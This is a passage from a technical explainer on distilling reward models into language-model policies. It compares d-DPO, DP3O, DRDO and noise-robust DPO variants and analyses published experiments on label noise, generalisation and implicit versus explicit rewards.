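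For the policy, however, the same difference is enormous. At β = 0.1 it means a log-ratio margin of 80 instead of 50, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about ten trillion. Users wouldn't notice if all of that came from making a negligible response even less likely, but widening the margin in a real network can also lower the probability of the preferred response. The squared loss protects better against runaway margins, while the soft-label loss is safer when scores are extreme. I expect the better choice to depend on how often the particular reward model produces such scores, which can't be determined from the algebra.

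### The arbitrary scale of reward scores

Both losses depend on the size of g, but reward models don't share a common unit. A reward model fitted to choices with Bradley–Terry has a fixed unit, because a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. A reward model trained to predict numerical ratings uses the raters' scale. Sun and colleagues trained one of each. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings unchanged but makes every target ten times as large.

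The factor η compensates for this. Setting βΔ equal to ηg gives the target for the policy's log-ratio margin:

Δ = (η/β) × g

The target depends only on the ratio η/β, so doubling η has the same effect on it as halving β. This explains an apparent disagreement about IPO, whose constant gap is 1 in the account by Fisch and colleagues and 1/2 in the RPO table. The RPO table uses a β half as large, so both versions give the same policy.

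For the squared loss, η is redundant:

(ηg − βΔ)² = η² × (g − (β/η)Δ)²

The factor η² scales the loss but does not change its optimum, so Sun and colleagues fix η at 1 and tune only β.

With soft labels, η also determines how close the labels are to 0 or 1. For a gap of 0.5, η = 1 with β = 0.1 and η = 10 with β = 1 both give the target Δ = 5, but the soft label is 62% in the first setting and 99.3% in the second. In the first, the upward push at Δ = 0 is about 1.8 times as strong as the downward push at Δ = 8, which is close to the squared loss's ratio of 5 to 3. In the second, it is 78 times as strong. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so soft labels behave much like squared errors when η and β are both small. When both are large, soft labels behave more like hard labels.

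Sun and colleagues tuned η between 1 and 100 for their offline soft-label runs, with β between 0.001 and 0.01. For a reward gap of 0.2, an η of 1 gives a soft label of 55%, while an η of 100 gives one indistinguishable from 100%. A method described as using soft labels can therefore train on nearly the same hard labels as DPO when η is high, and this setting is easy to overlook.

### Several responses to one prompt

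A reward model can score any number of responses to a prompt, so using only two wastes information. With K responses, we can match each response's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), to its score after subtracting from each its average over the responses to that prompt. The subtraction removes the unknown β log Z(x), which cancels on its own when we compare only two responses. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to image generators.

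Sun and colleagues subtract from each response's implicit reward the average over the other K − 1 responses, do the same to the scores, and sum the squared differences. If eᵢ is response i's implicit reward minus its score, this leave-one-out loss is a constant times the sum of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over all pairs, and each term is the ordinary squared distillation loss for that pair. With two responses, the loss is (g − βΔ)². With four, it is 2/9 of the sum over six pairs. Only three of the six score gaps are independent, because the others can be found by adding or subtracting those three, so the information grows with K and not with the number of pairs. When the policy generates the responses, this loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, a standard reinforcement learning method.

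Zhu and colleagues give higher-scoring responses more weight in the average, with a temperature setting that controls how much more. At a very high temperature the weights are equal, and the loss is again proportional to the sum over all pairs. At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on the best response, and the loss includes only the K − 1 gaps between that response and the others. Two-response reward distillation is a special case of their method. Unlike language models, image diffusion models have intractable exact log-probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the implicit reward from denoising errors.

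Soft labels extend to several responses through the softmax function, which exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. The teacher's probabilities for the responses in a group are the softmax of their scores (times η), and the policy's probabilities are the softmax of their implicit rewards. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and its derivative with respect to one response's implicit reward is the policy's probability for that response minus the teacher's.

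With the three scores from the earlier example, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.0, and η = 1, the teacher's probabilities are 78%, 12% and 11%. At the start of training the implicit rewards are all zero, so the policy's probabilities are 33% each. The softmax loss has derivatives of −0.44 for the best response and +0.22 and +0.23 for the others, so training lowers the two weak responses almost equally. The leave-one-out squared loss has derivatives of −2.9, +1.4 and +1.6, which are in nearly the same proportions. However, its derivatives grow without limit as the best score rises, while the softmax derivatives can't exceed 1 in size.

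### Mixing soft and hard labels

If the data already contain human labels, training can use them alongside the reward model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, do this in a method called Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). They first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy on

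α × (DPO loss) + (1 − α) × (soft-label loss)

where α lies between 0 and 1. Both parts are cross-entropies, so the sum is a single cross-entropy with an adjusted soft label:

α + (1 − α)σ(g)

where g is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. Setting α = 1 gives DPO and α = 0 gives pure soft-label distillation. Training widens the margin when σ(m) is below the adjusted label and narrows it when σ(m) is above. Zhang and colleagues compare this with label smoothing, in which a fixed number such as cDPO's c replaces the hard label. In DP3O the amount of smoothing varies with the reward model's uncertainty about each pair.

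If α = 0.5 and the reward model gives the labelled winner a 62% chance, the adjusted label is 81%, and the best implicit gap is about 1.46 instead of the reward model's 0.5. If the same pair had many labels, 62% of them for that answer, the average adjusted label would return to 62% and the best gap to 0.5. With only one label per pair, some of DPO's overconfidence remains, though the gap stays finite.

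The value of α also determines whether the reward model can reverse a label. At α = 0.5 it can't, because the adjusted label never falls below 50%, however strongly the scores favour the rejected response. At α = 0.2 the label reverses if the reward model gives the labelled winner less than a 37.5% chance. Raising α therefore gives more protection against a bad reward model but less against bad labels. Zhang and colleagues use one α for all pairs and suggest, as future work, relying less on the reward model where it is unreliable.

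They argue for distilling probabilities instead of rewards because, in their theory, accurate soft labels make the training loss less variable than hard labels do, and because DP3O beat d-DPO in their controlled tests. The first argument supports soft labels over DPO's hard labels, but it doesn't compare them with squared errors on reward gaps. The probability σ(g) and the gap g carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other. Any advantage over d-DPO therefore has to come from how the loss weights errors, or from the hard labels that DP3O keeps when α is above zero. The comparison with d-DPO doesn't by itself separate these two explanations.

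### Matching rewards in a separate head

All of the losses so far compare the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities. Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), which Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, introduced, doesn't. It adds a reward head to the language model, a small linear layer that reads the network's internal representation of a response and outputs a score. The loss on a pair is

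(g − (r̂₁ − r̂₂))² − λ(1 − p_w)^γ log [π(y_w | x) / (1 − π(y_l | x))]

The first term looks like d-DPO, but r̂₁ and r̂₂ are outputs of the reward head, not log-ratios of probabilities. Minimising it trains the language model to predict the teacher's reward gaps. The teacher has a similar head. Nath and colleagues train the teacher with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a language-modelling loss on the preferred responses, which they add to help it generalise to unfamiliar text.

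The squared term can change what the policy writes only through the layers that the reward head shares with the rest of the language model. Training the reward head alone, with those layers frozen, could reduce the squared error substantially without changing the probability of any response. In practice the shared layers do change, and learning to predict rewards may give them features that help the model write better responses, but the term does not specify which responses should become more likely.

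The second term acts on the policy's probabilities directly. Here λ sets its weight, and p_w is

p_w = σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x))

which is the preferred response's share of the two responses' combined probability. The factor (1 − p_w)^γ comes from focal loss, a technique from object detection that reduces the weight of examples a model already gets right. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely, 0.01 when p_w is 90%, and 0.81 when p_w is 10%. The logarithm mainly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Its denominator, as printed, slightly favours a higher probability for the rejected response as well, but a whole response is so improbable that 1 − π(y_l | x) is nearly 1 and the effect is negligible. Any substantial pressure against the rejected response has to come through the focal factor, which shrinks as that response becomes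 less likely.

The focal factor depends on p_w, which reflects the policy's current probabilities, not the strength of the human preference. Nath and colleagues present the factor as a way to keep learning from pairs on which people are nearly evenly split, but it is the same for a near-tie and for a clear preference that the policy hasn't learned yet. In both cases, training keeps pushing p_w toward 1. A soft label instead holds the implicit gap close to zero for a near-tie.

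DRDO has no reference model, which saves memory and removes the KL penalty from the objective. Without a reference model, p_w compares raw probabilities. Each extra token usually lowers a response's total probability, so a preferred response that is much longer than the rejected one can start with a p_w near zero just because of its length. DPO and d-DPO remove most of this effect at the start of training by dividing by the reference model's probabilities.

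d-DPO uses the reward gap to set a finite target for the odds between two responses, whereas DRDO sets a finite target only for the reward head. DRDO's preference term has no such target, so p_w can keep rising even after the reward head matches the teacher perfectly. The equivalence proof therefore doesn't apply to DRDO.

Nath and colleagues' case against earlier distillation is also partly mistaken. They state that on near-ties the squared distillation loss drives the odds between the two responses to infinity. But they define a near-tie as a pair with a reward gap of about zero, and (g − βΔ)² is then smallest when Δ is about zero, which keeps the odds close to the reference model's. DRDO may still work well for other reasons, and Nath and colleagues found in a small test that using both the reward-prediction and preference terms beat using either alone. That result supports combining the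 two, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a policy's own probabilities have to match the reward gaps.

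## What a reward model adds to the labels it was trained on

The teacher in distilled DPO is trained only on labels that the policy also has, which raises the question of what it can add. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, anything computed from a dataset carries at most as much information about the dataset's source as the dataset itself does. The reward gaps are derived from labels, which come from people's preferences, so the gaps can lose information about those preferences but can't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, raise this objection to RLHF in general, and Zhang and colleagues raise it to methods that relabel data with a reward model.

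The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the labels, but not how much a particular network will extract in one pass of training, so a reward model can still help as a teacher. It may be better suited to learning preferences than the policy is, and its soft labels may be less noisy than single human choices. It may also be larger than the policy or trained on more data, and it can score pairs that nobody has labelled. Of these advantages, only extra preference data or extra pretraining gives the reward model information that the policy lacks.

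### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the same labels produce identical policies if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions and both stages find the exact optimum. The version with a reference model also requires that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. The result holds regardless of how many labels there are or what they cover.

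The same reasoning applies to distillation, because the reward model and DPO minimise the same loss, one over g and the other over βΔ. If g and βΔ can take the same values, both have the same optimum, and a policy that matches the teacher's gaps is the same one DPO would produce without the teacher.

With one label per pair and enough flexibility, a reward model's best gaps are infinite, just as DPO's margins are. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that, in a simplified setting, the training loss of both kinds of model approaches zero, which is possible only if the gaps grow without limit. Distillation relies on finite gaps, so the reward model must either be less flexible than the policy or stop training before the gaps grow too large.

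*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes the further condition that, in every pair, the optimal RLHF policy must make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This condition fails in the earlier example where the rejected answer is still more likely after the policy reaches its target margin of 5. But it seems to be the wrong test of equivalence, because with many labels for that pair, DPO's best margin is also 5, and with one label it is infinite whether or not the condition holds.

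### Two reward models from one checkpoint

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's dialogue data, treated its scores as the truth, and relabelled the pairs according to Bradley–Terry so that the preference probabilities were known. They then trained two smaller models, an ordinary reward model as the explicit model and a DPO policy as the implicit one. Both started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open language models.

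On validation pairs, the explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the other model's. Both models also picked the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses sampled for each test prompt, and the explicit model was more accurate at every group size.

The comparison may be unfair to the implicit model. The main text gives both models the same learning rate, but the appendix lists 10⁻⁵ for the explicit model and 10⁻⁶ for the policies, with one pass over about 4,700 prompts. At the listed batch size, DPO gets only about 73 updates, so the implicit model may have learned less. The printed formula for its probabilities also omits β, which was 0.05. If the evaluation omitted it too, every implicit gap was 20 times too large. That would worsen the fit to the true probabilities but wouldn't affect the choice of best and worst, which depends only on order.

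Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers. Pythia-1.4B represents a text internally as 2,048 numbers. The explicit model uses about 2,000 parameters to turn these into one score. The implicit model uses the language model's ordinary output layer, which has about 103 million parameters because it computes a value for each of 50,304 possible tokens. Its reward for a response is a sum of log-ratios, one per token, so training can change the reward by adjusting any token's probability.

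They tested how much this flexibility matters by deciding the winner of every training pair with a coin flip, so a model could reduce its training loss only by memorising the labels. After three passes, DPO's training loss was close to zero, while the explicit model's was still near the level of guessing. On validation pairs with the original labels, DPO's loss rose and the explicit model's stayed about the same. The pattern held at every β they tried.

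Zhang and colleagues conclude that the explicit model cannot memorise such labels, but three passes are too few to show this. Both models share a network of over a billion parameters, and the output layer makes up only about 7% of the implicit model. The implicit reward also adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the same learning rate probably changes it much faster. The explicit model might memorise the labels too in a longer run. Slow memorisation may still be enough for distillation in practice, since reward models usually train for only one or two passes.

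Their Theorem 4.1 connects flexibility with accuracy. Suppose that a model class contains |F| possible preference functions, one of which is true, and that training picks the one under which n labels are most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error, measured by Hellinger distance, is then at most

2 log(|F|/δ) / n

For 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034 for a class of a million functions and 0.0061 for a class of a trillion. Where people are nearly evenly split, these bounds correspond to errors of about 6 and 8 percentage points. Real networks don't form finite classes, and a smaller class is less likely to contain the true function. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that the implicit model's error is larger.

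*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on DPO's estimation error for a task in which each response has d features but only k of them affect the reward. With n samples, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model trained to favor sparse solutions can have an error of about k log(d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 29 times as large, ignoring constants. This advantage depends on a reward-learning method designed to exploit sparsity, and the usual training recipe has no explicit step for that.

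### How implicit rewards generalise

According to Swamy and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found, before these experiments, that DPO's implicit reward generalised less well to unfamiliar data than an ordinary reward model. Swamy and colleagues then found a difference on familiar data in their own summarisation experiments. Explicit models predicted held-out preferences best, followed by implicit models without a reference model and then DPO's implicit rewards.

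Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly. UltraFeedback contains comparisons of chat responses, and RewardMATH contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
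| UltraFeedback | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the kind of task didn't. Implicit models did better when both were trained on chat and had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A distillation teacher mostly scores pairs like those it was trained on, so the results on familiar tasks matter most for distillation.

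Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response. In the simplest case, every response is a single token and training changes only the output layer, where each token has its own row of parameters. Raising one token's probability relative to another changes only those two tokens' rows, so the model learns nothing about tokens it hasn't seen, and its accuracy on them stays at 50%. The explicit model applies the same weights to the internal representation of every response, so it can treat an unseen token like a familiar one with a similar meaning. In a small experiment with longer responses, both kinds of model learned to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

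This is a problem for distillation too, because a distilled policy is still an implicit reward model. In the single-token case, the squared loss changes the same two rows as DPO. A better teacher corrects the targets on the training pairs, but it doesn't change how the policy generalises from them. Some of the teacher's advantage does seem to carry over, since Zhang and colleagues found that their distilled policies predicted preferences more accurately than DPO policies. When they repeatedly sampled new responses and labelled them with a reward model, the policy's final win rate was 72.69% with an explicit model and 66.76% with an implicit one.

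Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation, which holds even when the two classes are equally large. Judging a response is often simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training a reward model therefore produces a simple reward function, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. This explanation predicts that a reward model should add nothing where judging is as hard as writing.

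They tested the prediction in two ways. In their experiments with full-length summaries and ordinary preferences, an extra round of training on fresh responses ranked by a reward model had consistently helped. With two-word summaries, it raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the right order. A model that could judge by this standard would need to know the reference summary, and could then simply write it out. In this test the extra round did not help, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

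Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it generated no correct cycles. An implicit reward model evidently doesn't have to learn to write good answers to recognise them. The difficulty of writing therefore doesn't explain why implicit models judge less accurately, though it may still explain why some policies end up worse than others.

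### Less variance in exchange for the teacher's errors

Even a policy that learned preferences as well as a reward model could benefit from soft labels. Suppose that people choose the first of two answers 62% of the time and the policy's implicit gap is zero. A hard label pushes the gap up or down with a strength of 0.5, depending on who labeled the pair. The average push is 0.12 upwards, but the standard deviation is about 0.49, so about 16 labels must be averaged to reduce the noise to the size of the average push. A correct soft label pushes the gap up by 0.12 every time.

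Lemma 4.3 in Zhang and colleagues shows something similar for the loss. For any fixed policy, the loss computed with true preference probabilities varies no more between sampled datasets than the loss computed with hard labels. With true probabilities, the loss on each pair is the average of the hard-label loss over the labels people might have given, so the loss on the dataset varies only with which pairs are sampled.

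Nobody has the true probabilities, so Theorem 4.4 adds a penalty for using the teacher's estimates. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, it states that with high probability

expected loss ≤ training loss + variance term + (1 − α) × teacher error

where α is DP3O's weight on the hard labels. DPO (α = 1) has no teacher error but keeps all the variance from the labels. Lowering α reduces that variance and lets in more of the teacher's error. Zhang and colleagues accept that the trade is worthwhile only if the teacher is good enough.

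The variance term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Under Theorem 4.1, the teacher's error can shrink at the same rate, so neither method automatically gains an advantage from more data. Which bound is lower depends on how much more easily the teacher learns preferences than the policy does, so the variance argument partly depends on the argument about model classes.

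The theorem also treats the teacher as fixed, although in practice it has trained on the same labels. If the teacher had memorised them, its soft labels would be nearly 0% or 100%, and distillation would reduce to DPO, with the same variance. The coin-flip test is therefore more relevant to the theory than it first appears. Training one teacher on each half of the pairs and using it to score the other half would remove the dependence, but each teacher would have fewer labels to learn from.

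Theorem 4.1 also assumes that the true preference function is in the teacher's class. Zhang and colleagues tested a case where it probably wasn't, using a language model's verdicts as the true preferences. The explicit model predicted 82.4% of the verdicts correctly, but its probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points. Policies distilled from it beat the reference model 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.8% when the teacher was a language model fine-tuned as a judge and 70.4% when it was a language model only prompted to judge. The reported results don't include DPO, which has no teacher, so they don't show whether a flawed teacher is better than none.

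### Larger teachers and unlabelled pairs

The data-processing objection doesn't apply to a teacher with its own preference data, and it applies only weakly to a larger teacher, which may have learned more from pretraining. But size made little difference when Swamy and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was not discernibly better. If judging summaries is simple, a small model may already have learned most of what can be learned from the labels.

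Extra unlabelled data did little in their experiments either. The win rate barely changed when they nearly tripled the training set by adding prompts without human comparisons, sampling responses from the policy and ranking them with the reward model. They trained only on which response ranked higher, so training on the size of the reward gap might still help, but the result suggests that an unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs is less valuable than it sounds.

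Unlabelled pairs can matter more when the policy can't match every gap. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make the first response more likely without making the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. People usually prefer the first, and DPO raises θ until βθ is close to the true gap of 1. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 1 to 0.97. The labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and collecting more in the same proportions would not help.

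Distillation on the same pairs makes the same mistake, even with a perfect teacher. But a teacher that has learned all three scores can also supply gaps for the neglected pairs. If training uses all three pairs equally, the squared loss is proportional to

(1 + 2m)² + (1 − m)² + (2 + m)²

where m = βθ. The minimum is at m = −0.5, which raises the best response to 35% and the average reward to 1.02. For large β this is also the RLHF solution. DPO would move in the right direction too if the labels were spread evenly, but that would require people to label more pairs, whereas the teacher only has to score them. It must still have learned the best response's score from the few labels that include it.

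Shi and colleagues work out more generally who benefits when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

- If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy, RLHF and DPO do equally well.
- If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some cases.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because the policy can learn from the labels what the reward model would have lost.
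- If both are limited in the same way, they again do equally well. Otherwise the result depends on which has the better rewards, explicit or implicit.

Reward models can be weak in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 project that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A policy trained to match a weak model's reward differences also misses whatever that model failed to represent, so training directly on the labels may then be better.

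## Random label errors and near-ties

The calculations so far assume that every label accurately records what somebody preferred. Real datasets contain mistakes, because annotators misread answers, lose concentration or lack the knowledge to judge. A mistake can look the same as honest disagreement, but the two need different corrections.

### Two kinds of unreliable label

A flipped label records a preference backwards. The annotator preferred the first answer, but the dataset lists the second as the winner. The usual model of such errors gives every label the same probability ε of flipping, called the flip rate. If people prefer the first answer with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability

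(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A near-tie is a pair on which annotators would split about evenly, so p is close to 50%. Neither label is an error, since each accurately records one person's choice. Nath and colleagues distinguish near-ties from flips, and found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

When a label is flipped by mistake, training should recover the original preference, which may be strong. On a near-tie, it should leave the odds between the two answers roughly where the reference model put them. We can't distinguish these cases from a single label or from agreement rates. In the summarization project described earlier, two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs. We would see that rate if labelers made no mistakes and favored one answer 83% of the time on every pair, if every preference were certain and 17% of labels were flipped, or if 44% of pairs were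 clear and the rest were exact ties.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the true preference is always certain, so they count every minority verdict as an error. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in a real dataset are usually noisy. Some of that noise could be honest disagreement, which a correction for flipped labels would wrongly remove.

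Even a perfectly recorded near-tie can lead to errors if it is inconsistent with other comparisons. Nath and colleagues give an example with three responses. People prefer the second to the first 90% of the time and the third to the first 67% of the time, but split evenly between the second and the third. Under Bradley–Terry, scores of 0, 2.2 and 0.69 reproduce the first two figures but imply that the second response beats the third 82% of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would put that figure at about 59%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. With β = 0.1, distillation would then change the odds between the second and third responses by a factor of about 33, even though people like them equally. DPO with many labels would make the same error.

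### How flips shrink the reward gap

In the running example, the reward gap is 0.5 and people choose the first answer about 62% of the time. The table shows how flipped labels affect this pair and a clear-cut pair with a gap of 5. The gaps are those an ideal teacher would learn from unlimited noisy labels, and the odds assume β = 0.1 and a reference model that makes both answers equally likely.

| Flip rate ε | Labels for the first answer | Gap | Target odds | Gap of the confident pair |
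|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.50 | 148 to 1 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.45 | 51.2% | 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.20 |

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the gap between the preference probability and 50% by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below 0.5, the gap keeps its sign and the teacher still ranks the two answers correctly. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

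The confident pair's gap shrinks proportionally more, from 10 times the mild pair's to about 4 times, because flips cap the gap at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.85 at ε = 0.3, however strong the preference. Lowering β only partly corrects this. Reducing it from 0.1 to about 0.04 would restore the mild pair's target log-ratio margin of 5, but the confident pair's would be about 21 instead of 50. Flips therefore lose some of the information about preference strength that distillation is meant to pass on.

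Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels for every pair, flips lead an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy to the same reduced preference probability, so a teacher has no advantage. The two methods differ when each pair has only one label. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs like the mild one, all on different prompts, and 30% of labels flip. About 55 labels favour the better kind of answer and 45 favour the worse kind. If DPO can set each margin separately, its optimum has 55 infinite margins in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one. A reward model that treats the 100 pairs alike gives them all a gap of log(55/45), or 0.20.

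This protection depends on the reward model pooling similar pairs instead of memorising individual labels, which it did in the coin-flip test described earlier. It also needs enough pairs to pool. With 100 labels, the majority would favour the worse kind of answer by chance less than 1% of the time without flips, about 14% of the time at ε = 0.3, and more than a third of the time at ε = 0.45. To identify the direction of this mild preference as reliably as with clean labels, a reward model would need about 6.6 times as many labels at ε = 0.3 and 106 times as many at ε = 0.45.

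### Corrections that use the flip rate

Two variants of DPO try to deal with flips without a teacher. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at implicit gap m. Conservative DPO (cDPO), introduced earlier as a method with the same soft label for every pair, uses

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

This is constant label smoothing. With ε = 0.3, the recorded winner gets a soft label of 70% on every pair, and training stops at a gap of 0.85. A wrong label still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but only up to that gap.

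Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term and rescales:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes rDPO as an adaptation of an older technique for learning from noisy labels. Because of the subtraction, the rDPO loss averaged over correct and flipped labels equals ℓ(m), the loss that the correct label would give. With unlimited data, rDPO therefore has the same optimum as DPO on clean labels.

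The next table compares the best implicit gaps for the mild pair at ε = 0.3, when both corrections use the true rate. In the last column, positive values favor the response recorded as preferred, except for d-DPO, whose target doesn't depend on the recorded label if the teacher has pooled similar pairs.

| Method | Must know ε? | Best gap, many labels | Best gap, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 0.20 | infinite |
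| cDPO | a rough guess | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| rDPO | yes, accurately | 0.50 | infinite |
| d-DPO, ideal teacher | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |

cDPO doesn't undo the flips. They have already shrunk the gap from 0.5 to 0.20, and smoothing shrinks it again to 0.08. Its benefit is that it limits the damage that one wrong label can do.

Only rDPO recovers the original gap, but its correction causes problems on small datasets. With one label, its loss has no lower bound, and it keeps pushing towards the recorded winner however large the margin gets. DPO's push starts at 0.5 and fades to zero as the margin grows, while rDPO's at ε = 0.3 starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75. At ε = 0.45 it starts at 5 and never falls below 4.5. Correct and flipped labels have to cancel each other's large pushes, which requires many labels that affect the same margins.

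A wrong value of ε also causes errors that more data won't fix. If the true flip rate is 0.3 and rDPO assumes 0.4, the mild pair's best gap is about 1.07 instead of 0.5, and the confident pair's is infinite. Distillation needs no estimate of ε, but it passes on a teacher's reduced gap uncorrected.

### A test with a known flip rate

Zhang and colleagues tested all these methods on the Anthropic dialogues from their comparison of explicit and implicit models, with about 4,700 training prompts and 2,500 test prompts. The policies and the teacher were 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models that started from the same checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter reward model from that comparison served as the judge.

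The judge compared each policy's responses with the reference model's and with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the average of the two win rates, as percentages. Iterative DPO is the only method here that isn't offline. It repeatedly samples new responses from the policy and uses the teacher to label them.

| Method | Unflipped labels | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
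| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| cDPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| rDPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

The results at a flip rate of ε = 0.3 are the best evidence here that reward distillation resists random errors. DPO's win rate falls by about 14 points and d-DPO's by about 9, so d-DPO's lead grows from 1.3 points to 6.1. DP3O, which mixes the teacher's soft labels with the recorded hard ones, loses about 8 points and has the highest win rate at this flip rate. The average improvement in the judge's score over the reference model's responses also falls least for DP3O, from 1.39 to 1.13, compared with 1.33 to 0.91 for d-DPO and 1.22 to 0.66 for DPO.

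But rDPO, which has no teacher, does nearly as well as d-DPO at this flip rate. It won more often than d-DPO against the reference model (71.3% vs. 68.4%) and less often against the dataset's preferred responses (38.7% vs. 42.1%). Its result was only about 3 points lower than with unflipped labels, the smallest drop of any method. So a method can get this much protection without a teacher, at least when the correction uses a suitable flip rate.

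The poor results for cDPO and rDPO on unflipped labels come at least partly from confusing flips with near-ties. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.3 in both methods because about 30% of the labels already disagreed with the judge's ranking before they flipped any. Under Bradley–Terry, however, those labels are genuine minority verdicts, and the true flip rate is zero. With ε = 0.3, rDPO treats them as errors. It would raise the mild pair's best gap from 0.5 to about 1.4, and it would make the gap infinite for any pair with a preference of 70% or more. cDPO has the opposite effect, reducing the mild gap to 0.20. When 30% of the labels are actually flipped, 0.3 is the right setting for rDPO, and its advantage appears.

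The paper gives no other setting for the flipped runs, so at ε = 0.45 the correction was probably too weak. The main text describes the judge as the source of the training labels, but an appendix describes it only as an evaluator. If the appendix is right, the "unflipped" labels are human choices that already contain an unknown number of errors.

At ε = 0.45, the offline methods perform similarly. DPO, cDPO, rDPO and d-DPO are within 0.8 points of each other, and DP3O is about 2 points above them. Against the reference model alone, their win rates run from 51.7% to 54.2%, so none of them learned much, as the earlier calculation suggested. If 30% of labels disagree with the judge before any flips, about 48% do afterwards. For mild pairs, 4,700 such labels indicate the direction of a preference about as precisely as 44 clean ones. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread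 over repeated training runs. The use of 2,500 test prompts alone leaves a standard error of about 1 point on a win rate near 50%. DP3O's small lead may be real, but it needs replication.

Iterative DPO was the best method on unflipped labels but by far the worst at ε = 0.45. Its average win rate was 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. By the end, its responses beat the reference model's 16.8% of the time. A teacher with random scores would have left the policy near 50% on that comparison, so this teacher must have tended to give higher scores to responses that the judge rated worse.

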